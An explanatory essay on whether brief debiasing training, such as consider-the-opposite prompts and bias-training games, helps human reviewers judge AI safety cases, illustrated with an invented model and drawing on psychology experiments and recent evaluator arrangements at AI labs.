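# Whether short debiasing workshops improve AI safety case reviews, and how long the gains last

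## What reviewers of AI safety cases judge, and how bias can mislead them

Debiasing training teaches people to recognise and correct systematic errors in their own judgement. Trainers often deliver it as a single workshop, usually lasting 40 minutes to two hours, with no later practice. People who review the safety of new AI models seem like natural candidates because they must draw firm conclusions from evidence that often fits more than one interpretation. However, there appears to be no published trial of debiasing training on such reviewers, so we can only infer its value to them from experiments on other people doing other tasks. How far those results apply depends on what the reviewers do.

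Reviewers spend much of their time on dangerous-capability evaluations and safety cases. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the safety case's formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope, meaning the conditions under which the case holds. The developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. Everyone is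 supposed to presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

Safety cases are new in AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes them as "an aspirational north star". Buhl and colleagues concede that even in older industries there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

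### A small invented case

Suppose a developer wants to release a model called Heron. The top claim of its safety case is that Heron cannot give serious help with cyberattacks. This claim rests on two sub-claims, that Heron gives no real help to attackers who use known techniques and that it cannot devise new kinds of attack. The evidence is a test in which Heron solved 6 of 50 hacking tasks, or 12%. The developer had decided in advance that it would start to worry at 40%.

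The case is made up, but its structure follows a published template that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses as its worked example. Safety researchers call this type of case an inability argument because it claims the model is safe on the grounds that it lacks the ability to do the harm. The alternatives are to argue that the model has the ability but controls stop it, or that it has the ability but can be trusted not to use it.

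Reviewers work with defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if true, weaken or invalidate a step in the safety case. One example is "The testers gave Heron one attempt at each task, and a real attacker would make hundreds." Another is "Every task in the test had a known solution", which would leave the sub-claim about new kinds of attack unsupported.

The case for Heron is worth reading only if Heron is a fairly weak model. In December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. No developer could now make Heron's argument for those models. Reviewers of the strongest models have to judge safeguards instead, but they still face the questions below.

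### Four biases and five judgements

Confirmation bias is seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence in ways that favour a hypothesis one already holds. Anchoring is staying too close to the first number or judgement one encounters. Overconfidence is being surer than one's record warrants, as when someone claims 95% certainty about each of a hundred findings but is right about only eighty. The bias blind spot is believing oneself less biased than other people. Nobody seems to have measured these biases in safety case reviewers, so this section infers how each could affect a review.

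The format of a safety case may make a reviewer's bias worse. It puts the conclusion at the top and each piece of evidence under the claim it is meant to support, so the reviewer sees the developer's interpretation before the data. Engineers call the bad outcome "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues explain as a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps an argument. Buhl and colleagues point out that the same layout has an advantage, because outsiders can spot a weak step once the developer has written out every step, but this helps only reviewers who look for one.

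**Is the claim clear?** "Serious help" could mean help to a teenager or to a professional, and more help than a search engine gives or more than another AI model gives. A reviewer who has already seen the 12% will find it easy to choose whichever meaning it supports. This is confirmation bias, and it happens before the reviewer has begun to weigh the evidence. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can make a sweeping claim and accept lower confidence in the argument for it, or make a weaker, probabilistic claim with more confidence. The reviewer has to notice which the developer has done, and also check how the evidence is linked to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticize the published cyber template for resting the claim about novel attacks directly on evidence, with no argument in between. In Heron's case, somebody would have to explain why failing at old puzzles shows an inability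 to invent new attacks. A reviewer who expects the conclusion to be true may supply that explanation without noticing that the developer never did.

Reviewers judge whether a test measures the capability it is meant to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player looks for a hidden string of text on a vulnerable machine. Reviewers ask whether these exercises test real offensive ability "or merely puzzle-solving skills". They also ask whether the tasks are so hard that a model could fail all of them and still help a criminal.

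Confirmation bias would show up here as uneven scrutiny. If Heron had scored 60%, people would have checked the scoring script line by line. But everyone hoped for a low score like the 12% it got, so they could miss a bug that marks correct answers wrong. Ordinary good practice may reinforce this unevenness. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors with limited resources usually re-run results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is sensible, but what counts as surprising depends on what the assessor expected, and assessors are least likely to re-run a reassuring result far below the threshold unless someone flags it as critical.

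**Did the testers push the model hard enough?** A test score is a lower bound on what the model can do, because a more determined tester might get more out of it with different prompts, tools or numbers of attempts. The reviewer therefore has to estimate an ability that nobody has observed, which is the classic setting for anchoring. Suppose the score is 12%. She thinks of better prompts and extra attempts, adjusts upwards and stops at 20%, whereas a colleague who had read about the testing set-up but not the score might have guessed 35%. Safety margins do not remove the problem. In the specimen case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the developer adds a buffer for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and the size of that buffer gives the reviewer another anchor.

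Experts do misjudge how quickly models improve. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, and by December two models had solved a much harder one. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), an agency report, described the institute as caught off guard by the speed of progress. The missed forecast shows that "not much better than last time" is a poor default assumption about a new model, but it does not prove anchoring, since the institute may have reasoned well from what it knew in April.

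**Does the result hold in deployment?** Heron was tested in a closed environment with a few tools, but customers will connect it to others. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the software around it and its users change. They want auditors to state explicitly the conditions under which each finding is valid. An overconfident reviewer will state those conditions too loosely or leave them out.

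Reviewers can also anchor on their own earlier judgements when they review a case again. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, published an original and an updated review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report (METR, 2026). There is no sign that anything went wrong in that instance, but a reviewer who has already passed a case begins the next review with that verdict as her starting point.

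**Is the remaining doubt acceptable?** No safety case removes all doubt, so somebody has to say how much is left, and small errors add up fast. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the cyber case with just seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, they found, one needs about 99.3% confidence in each part. If the parts are independent, one multiplies:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

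A slightly overconfident reviewer might assign 99.3% confidence to each of seven components when her evidence warrants 95%. Her figures imply about 95% confidence in the conclusion, but the evidence supports only 0.95⁷, or about 70%. An error of about four percentage points per component, which would be hard to notice in conversation, becomes an error of 25 points in the conclusion. This calculation depends on the structure of the argument. Barrett and colleagues note that the problem might be less severe where several separate lines of argument support the same claim.

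The same paper compares the reviewer to a weather forecaster who is wrong about one sunny-day forecast in twenty and can therefore be 95% confident in the next one. But forecasters learn every evening whether they were right, while safety case reviewers have almost no record against which to check their confidence, because they have seen few cases and the disasters in question are rare.

The bias blind spot does harm indirectly, because people who don't see their own bias think they can skip the precautions against it. Barrett and colleagues describe the "inevitable blindspots" of developers who assess their own systems, and recommend bringing in challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws. A developer's safety team that thinks it is unusually fair-minded will see less need for such challengers. Outside reviewers can make the same mistake by treating their independence as proof of their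 objectivity. Bias can also work against release, since a reviewer who entered the field convinced that AI models are dangerous may dismiss a sound test as easily as an optimist accepts a bad one.

### Bias, noise and conflict of interest

Bias, in the strict sense, is error that leans in one direction. Noise is variation that occurs when reviewers read the same file and reach different answers for no good reason. People loosely call any untrustworthy review "biased", and a workshop could at best help with some of the problems they mean.

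Suppose the probability that Heron would give serious help to an attacker is really 10%. One panel of five reviewers estimates it at 2%, 3%, 3%, 3% and 4%. They nearly agree, but all of them are too low, by seven points on average. A second panel estimates 1%, 4%, 10%, 15% and 20%. Its average is exactly right, though four of its five members are off by at least five points. The two panels have about the same average squared error (49.4 and 48.4), but they need different remedies. Averaging the answers corrects the second panel's error but leaves the first panel's estimate seven points too low. Debiasing training is meant to reduce the kind of bias the first panel shares, and it could do so without reducing the scatter among reviewers' answers.

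In a real review, nobody knows that the correct figure is 10%. An outsider looking at the biased panel sees only that five experts closely agree, which looks reassuring.

A conflict of interest is a separate problem, in which a reviewer stands to gain or lose by the verdict. It can bias reviewers without their knowledge, and it can also lead a reviewer who sees a flaw to keep quiet about it. Exercises in recognising anchoring will not help with that deliberate silence, which has to be addressed through contracts and rules. Brundage and colleagues ask for disclosure of financial relationships, terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods when people move between auditing and industry.

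### Who reviews, and on what terms

Developers' own staff do some of the reviewing. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, for example, drafted an internal review of the company's report on sabotage risk, and METR read that draft while preparing its own outside assessment. Government bodies such as the AI Security Institute run their own tests. Outside organisations have long worked from a distance, often from public information, though some have examined a developer's argument in detail, as with a Google DeepMind safety case. Since autumn 2026, some of these organisations have also had staff inside the laboratories.

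Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company's criteria for evaluators include expertise, including knowing how evaluations can go wrong, and independence, which rules out holding equity in the company under review. The team has six members, and Anthropic can demand the removal of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

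In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Prior beliefs influence a reviewer's judgement most when the evidence is ambiguous, and here outsiders cannot see the evidence, so hardly anyone outside the two organisations could catch an error of judgement by METR's staff.

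OpenAI followed in mid-November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay in which its staff may read safety case documents. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves each staff member, decides on requests for further access, and bars publication of results about models it uses only internally.

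Some researchers think this is far too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Conversations with staff, she said, "help you find your blind spots". Restricted access also limits what training could achieve, because even a reviewer with perfect judgement cannot weigh a defeater in a message she isn't allowed to read.

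### What would count as an improvement

Psychologists who test debiasing training distinguish near transfer, far transfer and retention. Near transfer is improvement on new test items that resemble those used in training. A reviewer who learns about anchoring from a quiz about river lengths, and then does better on a quiz about building heights, has shown near transfer. Far transfer is improvement on a different kind of task, in another setting, with no reminder of the training. She would show far transfer if she opened the Heron file some weeks later and wrote down her own estimate before looking at the developer's 12%. Retention is how much of the gain remains when researchers test people again later.

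To compare experiments that use different tests, researchers convert results into a standardised effect size, written d, or g when they add a correction for small samples. It is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individuals within the groups vary:

d = (mean of trained group − mean of untrained group) / pooled standard deviation

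If trained reviewers find 6 of 10 planted flaws on average, untrained reviewers find 5, and the pooled standard deviation is 2, then Cohen's d = (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5. With bell-shaped scores, the average trained reviewer would do better than about 69% of the untrained ones. If d had shrunk to 0.3 two months later, retention would be 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. Because d depends on how much scores vary, the same gain of one flaw would give a d of only 0.25 in a group with twice the standard deviation. A large d on a quiz about anchoring would not show that reviewers find more flaws in safety cases.

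The question is whether one short workshop changes any of the five judgements when a reviewer assesses a real safety case, and how long any change lasts. Apollo's team will be inside OpenAI for four months. If its members took a workshop on their first morning, the benefit would have to last until they wrote their conclusions.

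## Asking reviewers to consider the opposite

The simplest technique a workshop could teach a team like Apollo's is to consider the opposite, which means looking for reasons one's current judgement might be wrong. It takes a minute to explain. Psychologists have tried versions of it on students, car mechanics, police officers and social workers, and more recently on people checking an AI model's answers. It helped some groups and made no difference to others.

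The technique is based on the idea that people tend to test one hypothesis at a time. A reviewer who suspects that Heron is harmless looks for signs that it is, finds a few and stops, without asking what she would expect to see if it were dangerous. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, traced several biases to this failure to think about possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs.

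Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, explain anchoring in much the same way. They suggest that if you ask a German whether the average car costs more or less than 40,000 marks, she will test the possibility that it costs exactly 40,000 by recalling facts that fit, such as the price of a Mercedes. Those facts are still easy to recall when she gives her own estimate, so the estimate is too close to 40,000. They call this selective accessibility. On this account, a reviewer who has just read that Heron solved 12% of its tasks would most easily think of facts that make 12% seem right.

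If they are correct, trying harder will not help much, because people cannot weigh a fact that never came to mind. Mussweiler and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which neither a prize for the best estimate nor an explicit warning about the anchor reduced anchoring, even when the warning included the direction of the anchor's pull. These results are discouraging for any workshop that only describes the biases. They argue that a person can adjust for an anchor only if she knows which way it has pushed her and how far, but she can argue against it if she wants an accurate answer and suspects that the anchor has influenced her.

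### Students, mechanics and a dented Opel

Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 people in all, one on how people take in new evidence on social issues and the other on how they check an impression of somebody's personality. They told some participants outright to consider the opposite, and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility harder to overlook. For comparison, they told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than telling people to be fair did.

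Asking people to be fair gives those who already think they are fair nothing to do differently. A review form with the instruction "assess the evidence objectively" has the same weakness. It might be better to ask reviewers whether they would have considered the same 50 tasks a good test if Heron had solved 30 of them.

Mussweiler and colleagues tested whether the technique works on experts who have the facts in front of them. An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett with a small dent to the workplaces of 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years in the trade. He asked whether the car was still worth repairing, and told half of them he thought it should sell for 5,000 marks and the other half 2,800. He then told half of each group that a friend thought his figure was too high (if he had said 5,000) or too low (if he had said 2,800), and asked for arguments against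 his figure. Finally, he asked all of them to value the car.

Without the extra question, experts who had heard the customer suggest 5,000 marks valued the car at 3,563 on average, and those who had heard 2,800 valued it at 2,520, a gap of 1,043 marks. With the extra question, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783, a gap of 347 marks, so arguing against the anchor removed about two-thirds of its effect.

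This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. Each of the four groups had only 15 people, and the difference between the two gaps was barely statistically significant. The friend's remark may also have worked as a second opinion, regardless of the reasons the mechanics came up with. However, among experts who had heard the high figure, those who produced more objections tended to give lower valuations, as one would expect if the reasons themselves had an effect. That correlation was modest (r = −0.39) and not statistically significant.

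Other experiments that Mussweiler and colleagues describe had similar results. Chapman and Johnson had people compare the chance of a Republican winning the presidency with the last two digits of their social security number. The digits influenced the estimates of people who then listed no reasons or a reason that agreed with the anchor, but not the estimates of people who listed a reason against it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1980 that people became less confident in an answer after listing arguments against it, which suggests that the technique may also help with overconfidence.

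In a second experiment in the same paper, Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students how likely it was that Chancellor Kohl would win the next German election and that Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. Each question came with an anchor of 20% or 80%, which the students believed was random. Students listed three arguments for the outcome, three against it, or none. Listing arguments for the outcome raised the estimates and listing arguments against it lowered them, whichever anchor the students had seen. But the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor estimates did not reliably shrink, which complicates the earlier result.

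So the arguments seem to help only when they push against the reviewer's existing error. A reviewer who has anchored on Heron's 12% would benefit from listing reasons why the model might be more capable than it looks. The same exercise would make a colleague who already overrates the danger even less accurate, and that colleague needs to hear the case for the developer. Mussweiler and colleagues concede in a footnote that considering the opposite can distort a judgement that was already accurate.

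### Reading Heron's score twice

A calculation with invented figures shows how much could hang on this. Suppose a reviewer believes, before she sees any score, that there is an 80% chance that Heron lacks the capability to give serious help with cyberattacks. If it does lack it, she thinks, the probability of a low score like 12% is 0.9. She also needs to know how probable a low score would be if Heron had the capability. If she is testing only one hypothesis, she may never stop to ask. Suppose she takes it for granted that a capable model would do well, and so in effect uses 0.1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives her new belief that Heron lacks the capability:

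(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.72 / 0.74 ≈ 97%

Now suppose the review form asks her to imagine that Heron is dangerous and to explain the 12% anyway. She thinks of clumsy prompts and of the single attempt the testers allowed at each task. A capable model, she decides, might well have scored badly on this test, and she raises the 0.1 to 0.5:

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.72 / 0.82 ≈ 88%

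If the developer's board will release Heron only when the reviewer is at least 95% sure, it releases the model on the first reading but not on the second, although the test and her starting belief are the same in both. Her belief drops below 95% once she puts the probability that a dangerously capable model would score low above about 0.19, so an estimate well under 0.5 is enough to stop the release.

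The arithmetic doesn't show whether 0.1 or 0.5 is the better figure. If experts had written the prompts and given Heron hundreds of attempts, 0.1 might be about right, and a reviewer who persuaded herself that the figure was 0.5 would be holding back a safe model. Asking her to consider the opposite helps most if it leads her to find out how the testers prompted Heron and how many attempts they gave it. Each answer should raise or lower her figure.

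### When the technique fails

*When Debiasing Backfires*, by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), reports that asking people for ten counter-reasons works less well than asking for two. The study tested hindsight bias, the tendency to feel, once one knows how something turned out, that one could have predicted it. Students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most then learned who had won, with some hearing it was the British and others the Gurkhas, and estimated how likely they would have thought that outcome if nobody had told them.

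In the second of two experiments, with 79 students, those who did not know the outcome of a war put the probability of a given side winning at 48%. Those told that side had won said 58%. Students who knew the outcome but also listed two ways the war might have gone differently said 54%, which was not a significant improvement. Those asked for ten ways said 68%. They listed nearly nine on average and rated the difficulty at 6 on a seven-point scale, against 3 for those asked for two. Sanna and colleagues' explanation is that people who struggle to think of ways the Gurkhas could have won conclude that there cannot have been many.

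The same thing could happen to a reviewer who has to fill ten boxes with doubts about Heron, runs out after six and decides that the case must be pretty sound. But there are serious reasons to distrust the experiment. Lawrence Sanna, its first author, resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after questions about his work. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* covers the retraction of a paper on the same subject, the feeling of ease in judgements of the past. In a letter to Psychological Science, Sanna called the data in another retracted paper invalid.

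The 2002 paper was not among the retractions, but the psychologist Uli Schimmack advises against citing it as evidence in *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (Replication Index, 2021). He examined nine effects from six of Sanna's papers, including this one, and found that all were larger than one standard deviation, far above what other researchers get. Norbert Schwarz, a co-author, replied that he had no reason to doubt that the pattern would replicate, though he had not been present when Sanna ran the experiments.

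The wider research on the feeling of ease does not settle whether asking for ten reasons backfires. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) pooled 142 papers in which people listed either a few or many examples of something and then made a judgement. According to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), it found a moderate effect of about d = 0.4, even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Yet a replication in a large national sample failed, and so did the first preregistered direct replication. Asking for two reasons is still the sensible choice, because it takes less time and avoids the risk of backfiring.

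A more basic worry is that people may list their counter-reasons and then decide as they would have anyway. Featherston, Shlonsky and colleagues (2019), in *Interventions to Mitigate Bias in Social Work Decision-Making*, searched ten databases and found only four relevant studies. One tested a consider-the-opposite approach and reported no effect on decisions. By contrast, Fahsing, Rachlew and May (2023), in *Have you considered the opposite?*, report a promising effect on 100 sworn police officers. However, they measured the alternative hypotheses that the officers formulated, and an officer can formulate an alternative without changing the decision about whom to charge.

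Another trial with social workers had a better result. WWCSC's *Good judgement and social worker decision making* (2020), from a British research centre for children's social care, describes a randomised trial of three very brief online exercises. In one, social workers read about confirmation bias and considered how somebody else might interpret the same referral. They then forecast what would happen in two more cases. Their accuracy improved from the equivalent of 25th best out of 100 to 10th best, according to Cardiff University's *New research shows the potential for improving social work decision-making*. The other exercises, including practice at judging one's own confidence, had no effect on accuracy. This result is stronger evidence than the police study because forecasts can be checked against what happens. But the social workers made them straight after the exercise, so the trial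 cannot show whether the benefit lasted until the following week.

### People checking an AI model's answers

The experiments closest to AI safety review are in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). Participants judged answers from AI models that they knew were usually, but not always, right. In the first study, 192 people each faced four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, questioned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and then answered again. Before the questioning, half of them read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. This is a version of considering the opposite in which people are given the opposing case instead of coming up with it themselves.

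Overall, the arguments gave no reliable advantage. People who read them were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who did not, a difference that may be due to chance. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants as a whole would have done better by always accepting its first answer.

On the questions the model got wrong, though, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate than those who had not. They were also harder to sway in general. Their odds on the model's answer roughly tripled on average after the conversation, while the other group's rose about fivefold. Human checks are meant to catch wrong answers, so the accuracy result may be the most useful finding for safety reviewers. However, Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

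People who had read both arguments were more doubtful, but they also had worse Brier scores (0.376 against 0.329), which measure how far someone's stated probabilities fall from the truth. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the other group's greater trust in a model that was usually right. A safety reviewer who learns to doubt will likewise be less sure of many true claims. That may be worth accepting when a missed flaw would do much more harm than a delay.

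The second study gave people more time and better pay. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They all first saw an answer from GPT-4, a stronger model, with its reasoning, and again three-quarters of the answers were right. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. The list did not help, as its users were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. The quality of the list may have been part of the problem, since experts thought that only about 40% of the points would lead a non-expert to anything useful.

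More worryingly, the research made both groups more confident in the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that whenever people found support for any of the model's claims, they became more confident in its conclusion. A reviewer could easily make the same mistake with a safety case, because it contains many claims she can check, and in a competent one most of them will be true. If she behaves like the freelancers, every detail she confirms in Heron's file will make her more confident in the top claim, even if the detail has no bearing on it.

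Ten other people did the same task without seeing an AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but two of them beat all 106 people who had seen one. Although ten people are too few to prove much, the result gives some reason to let at least one reviewer study the test before reading the developer's conclusions.

The first study also gives a real example of a model doing better when questioned differently. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning it on a set of 72 questions. The most successful participant's method, which relied on long exchanges, raised the model's score from 75% to 84.9%. A gain of about ten points would not take Heron from 12% to its developer's 40% threshold, but this one came from an online participant who had only a chat window.

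### A question on the form or a habit to remember

In most of these experiments, somebody asked people to consider the opposite at the moment they needed to. The experimenter with the Opel even told the mechanics which way to argue. A workshop demands much more of reviewers. Some weeks later, without a prompt, a reviewer has to notice that she has settled on a view, remember the technique and work out what the opposite view would be before she can look for reasons to support it. The social workers' exercise came closest to testing this, but they went straight on to their next cases, with no gap of weeks.

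Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, note that most debiasing studies test people just after training, on the same type of task. They add that teaching people about biases in the abstract has not been enough to reduce those biases. Success with a prompt is therefore weak evidence that a workshop teaching the same idea as a habit would work, and the habit may also fade.

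Reviewers don't have to remember a question that is printed on the review form, which is one advantage of checklists. For Heron it might read: "Suppose this model can do serious harm. Give two reasons why it might still have scored 12%, and say what evidence would rule out each of them." Naming the evidence turns vague unease into defeaters that the developer can answer. A reviewer who is inclined to reject the case should instead explain how a harmless model could have produced whatever alarmed her. It would also help to have reviewers estimate, before they see the score, how likely a capable model would be to fail the test, because the 12% will anchor any estimate they make afterwards.

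A form can also fail, because people learn to fill in boxes without thinking. If everyone answers a prompt with the same two sentences, it adds paperwork without improving safety. A workshop might help here. Reviewers could spend an hour answering the prompt for old safety cases with known flaws, then check which of their reasons would have exposed a flaw and which were padding. The form would remind reviewers to consider the opposite, so the training would only have to improve their answers.

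## What games, videos and lectures teach in one session

In an hour or two, a trainer can give reviewers a lecture, a video, a set of problems or a computer game. Most sessions combine some of the four strategies that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposed in 1982 for training people out of bias. Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020), in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, list these as warning people that they may be biased, telling them which way the bias will push them, giving them feedback on their own judgements, and coaching them at length.

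A trainer could warn a reviewer who has anchored on Heron's 12% that the first number she reads may influence her. To teach her the direction of the bias, the trainer would add that her own estimate will probably end up too close to 12%. To give feedback, the trainer could have her estimate the abilities of some older models that researchers now understand well, then show her how much each anchor shifted her estimate. Coaching would mean repeating this with new cases and advice until she corrected for the anchor unprompted.

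Warnings are easy to give, but they failed in the anchoring experiments that Mussweiler and colleagues cite. Coaching has often taken a whole course, such as the critical thinking class at Florida State University that reduced four common reasoning biases. The makers of one game tried to fit all four debiasing strategies into about an hour.

### An hour in Terry Hughes's apartment

IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, used its Sirius programme to test whether video games could make analysts less biased. The programme paid several teams to build games and dropped the weaker teams after each round of tests. The contractor Leidos and its partners, one of the two teams that lasted to the end, made *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*. The game targets confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining people's behaviour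 by their character while overlooking their circumstances.

*Missing* (Symborski, Barton and colleagues, 2014) describes a session step by step. In a short opening film, the player learns that Terry, a sociable New Yorker, has been missing for a day. Terry's brother asks the player, a neighbour, to look for clues in Terry's apartment. By now the player has a hypothesis that somebody has abducted Terry. Some of the objects the player can click on fit this hypothesis, such as a red smear on the refrigerator. Others suggest that Terry planned to leave, such as a gap in a row of suitcases, and some are irrelevant, such as dry cleaning on a door knob. The software records which objects the player examines and which the player treats as important.

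She also takes a phone call from a woman named Stephanie, who sounds abrupt and vague. Another character then asks whether Stephanie is an evasive person. A player who says yes commits the fundamental attribution error, because she doesn't know what was happening at Stephanie's end of the line.

Players don't yet know that the game is about bias. Symborski, Barton and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Design and Development of Serious Games Using Iterative Evaluation* that people who don't know the game's purpose are more likely to make the mistakes it teaches about, which makes the later lesson more personal.

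Each of the game's three episodes ends with a review that teaches the player about biases. Experts define each bias in films of two or three minutes. The player rates how biased she was in each scene and how she compares with the average player. If she rates herself as much less biased than average, she may be showing the bias blind spot. She then gets personal feedback on what she did, whether it was biased and what she could do instead. She hears a true story about the same error, such as how analysts concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Finally, she solves practice problems and learns immediately whether she got them right.

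*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) describes a game with eight decisions that test for confirmation bias. The business students in the study played it for 80 to 100 minutes.

While testing a sequel, *Missing: The Final Secret*, the designers found that many players objected to being told they had given a biased answer, and were less receptive to feedback afterwards. The designers reworded the feedback to suggest that bias might have affected the answer. Expert reviewers may be at least as sensitive, but the softer wording also makes it easier for someone with a bias blind spot to decide that the comment doesn't apply to her.

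### The cake and the cards

In one of the game's problems, someone bakes a cake with margarine, honey and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients, presumably butter, sugar and white flour. The cake turns out well, and she thinks the honey is the reason. How should she test this?

Players learn to test the honey theory by replacing the honey with sugar and changing nothing else, which means baking with margarine, sugar and brown flour. She can conclude that the honey mattered if this cake is worse than the first, and that it wasn't the reason if the cake is just as good. Keeping the honey and going back to butter and white flour is a tempting alternative, but she would learn very little from a good result, because a cake made with butter, white flour and ordinary sugar would probably have been good as well.

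Suppose Heron's testers used simple prompts, few tools and a single attempt at each task, and a reviewer suspects the single attempt explains the low score. By the cake rule, she should ask for a new test with many attempts but the same prompts and tools. That test would only help her find the cause of the low score. To learn the worst that Heron can do, she should ask the testers to improve the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts together.

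Sellier and colleagues report that the game also teaches the psychologist Peter Wason's four-card task, in which people test a rule of the form "if P, then Q". A version for safety reviewers might use the rule "If a model can do serious harm, it scores at least 40% on our test." Each card stands for a model, with its true ability on one side and its score on the other. The visible sides read "can do serious harm", "cannot do serious harm", "scored 60%" and "scored 12%". The reviewer has to decide which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is false.

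The reviewer needs the first card and the fourth, because only a dangerous model with a low score would break the rule. Many people would pick the first and the third, because a dangerous model with a high score fits the rule. But the third card can't break it, since the rule covers only dangerous models and still stands if the model that scored 60% turns out to be harmless. Players learn the general lesson that looking for "P and not Q" is more informative than looking for "P and Q".

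Heron is the fourth card, and nobody can turn it over directly, because its true ability is what the review is meant to establish. The reviewer could check the first card more easily, by asking the developer to run the same 50 tasks, with the same prompts and the same single attempt, on a model already known to be dangerous. If that model also scored about 12%, Heron's score would be almost no evidence that Heron is safe.

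### Mentors, a professor and a lecture

In MACBETH, another game for intelligence analysts, players try to prevent terrorist attacks by gathering information and settling on a hypothesis. Computer-generated mentors comment on their choices. When a player judges a suspect by his personality, for example, a mentor says "Not quite" and advises the player to look for clues about the situation.

In *Mitigation of Cognitive Bias with a Serious Game*, Dunbar, Jensen and colleagues (2017) tested the game on 508 people at two American universities. Confirmation bias did not depend on whether the mentors spoke up during play or only at the end, or on whether people played for 30 or 60 minutes. On a scale from 0 to 28, where higher is better, all participants together averaged 10.2 before training. Those who played once averaged 11.5 afterwards. Those who watched a training video averaged 9.1, so there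 is no sign that it helped.

IARPA supplied a 30-minute video, *Unbiasing Your Biases*, for comparison with *Missing*. It covers the same three biases. A narrator explains mental shortcuts and how they can mislead, actors portray people committing each bias, and viewers hear what went wrong and how to avoid it. The last two minutes are a review. *Game-based Training to Mitigate Three Forms of Cognitive Bias* (Clegg, Martey and colleagues, 2014) also compared a game with a video, which had many jokes and a "professor" who analyzed each scene. The game, a series of nine rooms with puzzles, reduced bias more than the video did. Among other devices, it used a pair of scales to remind players to balance confirming evidence with disconfirming evidence.

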